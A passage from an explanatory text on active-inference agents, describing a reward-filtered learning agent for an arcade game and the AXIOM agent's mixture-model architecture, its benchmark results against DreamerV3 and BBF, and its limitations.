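- It continued to play at random but learned only from stretches of play that included a reward. After each stretch, it removed transitions that led to a loss or had no known connection to a reward within 32 steps.
- It then planned by working backwards from the rewards to find the shortest route to one, and went on learning as it played.

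The second phase ended after about 170 stretches of play, when the agent knew 64 rewarded states, each of which it could reach from the others. It then played 50 games perfectly, with the maximum of 11 rewards and no losses in each. It had learned only about 1,000 of the game's 258,552 possible transitions. When the researchers stopped the second phase at 32 such states, the agent made occasional mistakes, most of which it could correct with further play.

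Friston and colleagues compare this to learning to ride a bicycle without learning all the ways to fall off. Learning this way is efficient, but the agent's preferences now determine which facts enter its model. In Demski's terms, the predictor has lost its protection. Suppose a move led to a reward one time in ten and to a loss the other nine. If the agent discarded the losses, it could conclude that the move reliably leads to the reward, much as the gambler in the earlier example overestimated his luck. The arcade game was predictable enough that discarding losses did little harm.

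Mistakes in the game were also reversible, because the agent lost a point for a missed ball and the ball then reappeared. Friston and colleagues think it highly unlikely that the method would ever learn chess, since checkmate ends the game and the method works by finding ways to return to rewarded states repeatedly.

Letting the model grow doesn't help with every kind of wrong model either. The agent adds to its model when it can't explain an observation, but some false models, such as the one that attributes the sprinkler's effect to rain, explain everything the agent observes. Likewise, the agent in the corridor has no reason to revise its view of door B.

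### Learning games in 10,000 steps

Conor Heins and colleagues combine growing and shrinking in a single agent in *AXIOM* (2025). The agent, also called AXIOM, learns simple video games from their pixels, and its model has four parts:

| Part | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| Slot mixture model | Assigns each pixel to an object with a position, colour and size |
| Identity mixture model | Sorts objects into types by colour and shape |
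| Transition mixture model | Keeps a library of simple motions, such as falling or bouncing, that all objects share |
| Recurrent mixture model | Predicts which motion comes next, and the reward, from the object's state, the nearest other object and the agent's action |

Each part is a mixture, which explains data as coming from one of several components. After every frame, AXIOM updates its beliefs about the objects and the components by reducing variational free energy. It doesn't use gradients or store old frames for retraining. When no existing component explains the data, it adds one. From time to time it uses Bayesian model reduction to merge components that do the same job, which helps it generalise. For example, if it has learned separately that a ball bounces off the left and right ends of a paddle, merging the two components could let it predict a bounce off the middle.

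AXIOM chooses its actions by predicting their consequences with this model, and can score actions higher if they would reduce its uncertainty about the components. It learns and plans throughout the game, with no separate learning phase, but learning and planning remain different steps. The recurrent mixture model also predicts the reward, and AXIOM learns from a low reward in the same way as from a high one. Planning then uses those predictions. AXIOM therefore keeps what it has learned about events separate from its preferences, unlike the agent that learned only from rewarded play.

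Heins and colleagues tested AXIOM on ten games of their own design, allowing 10,000 steps of play in each. They report that it learned faster and scored higher than two popular deep reinforcement learning systems, DreamerV3 and BBF. Such systems typically need much more data. AXIOM did even better in most games when the researchers set by hand how close objects must be to interact, but they had to tune that distance for each game.

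The result is good evidence that the right assumptions can replace much experience. It is weaker evidence about what AXIOM would do if its assumptions were wrong, because all ten games consist of a few plainly coloured objects that move smoothly and occasionally collide, as the model assumes. AXIOM can add objects, types and motions to its model, but not a new kind of component. It predicts interactions mainly from the nearest object, so a game in which a switch opened a door on the far side of the screen might be hard for it. Heins and colleagues say they have not yet tried it on the more complicated control tasks common in reinforcement learning.
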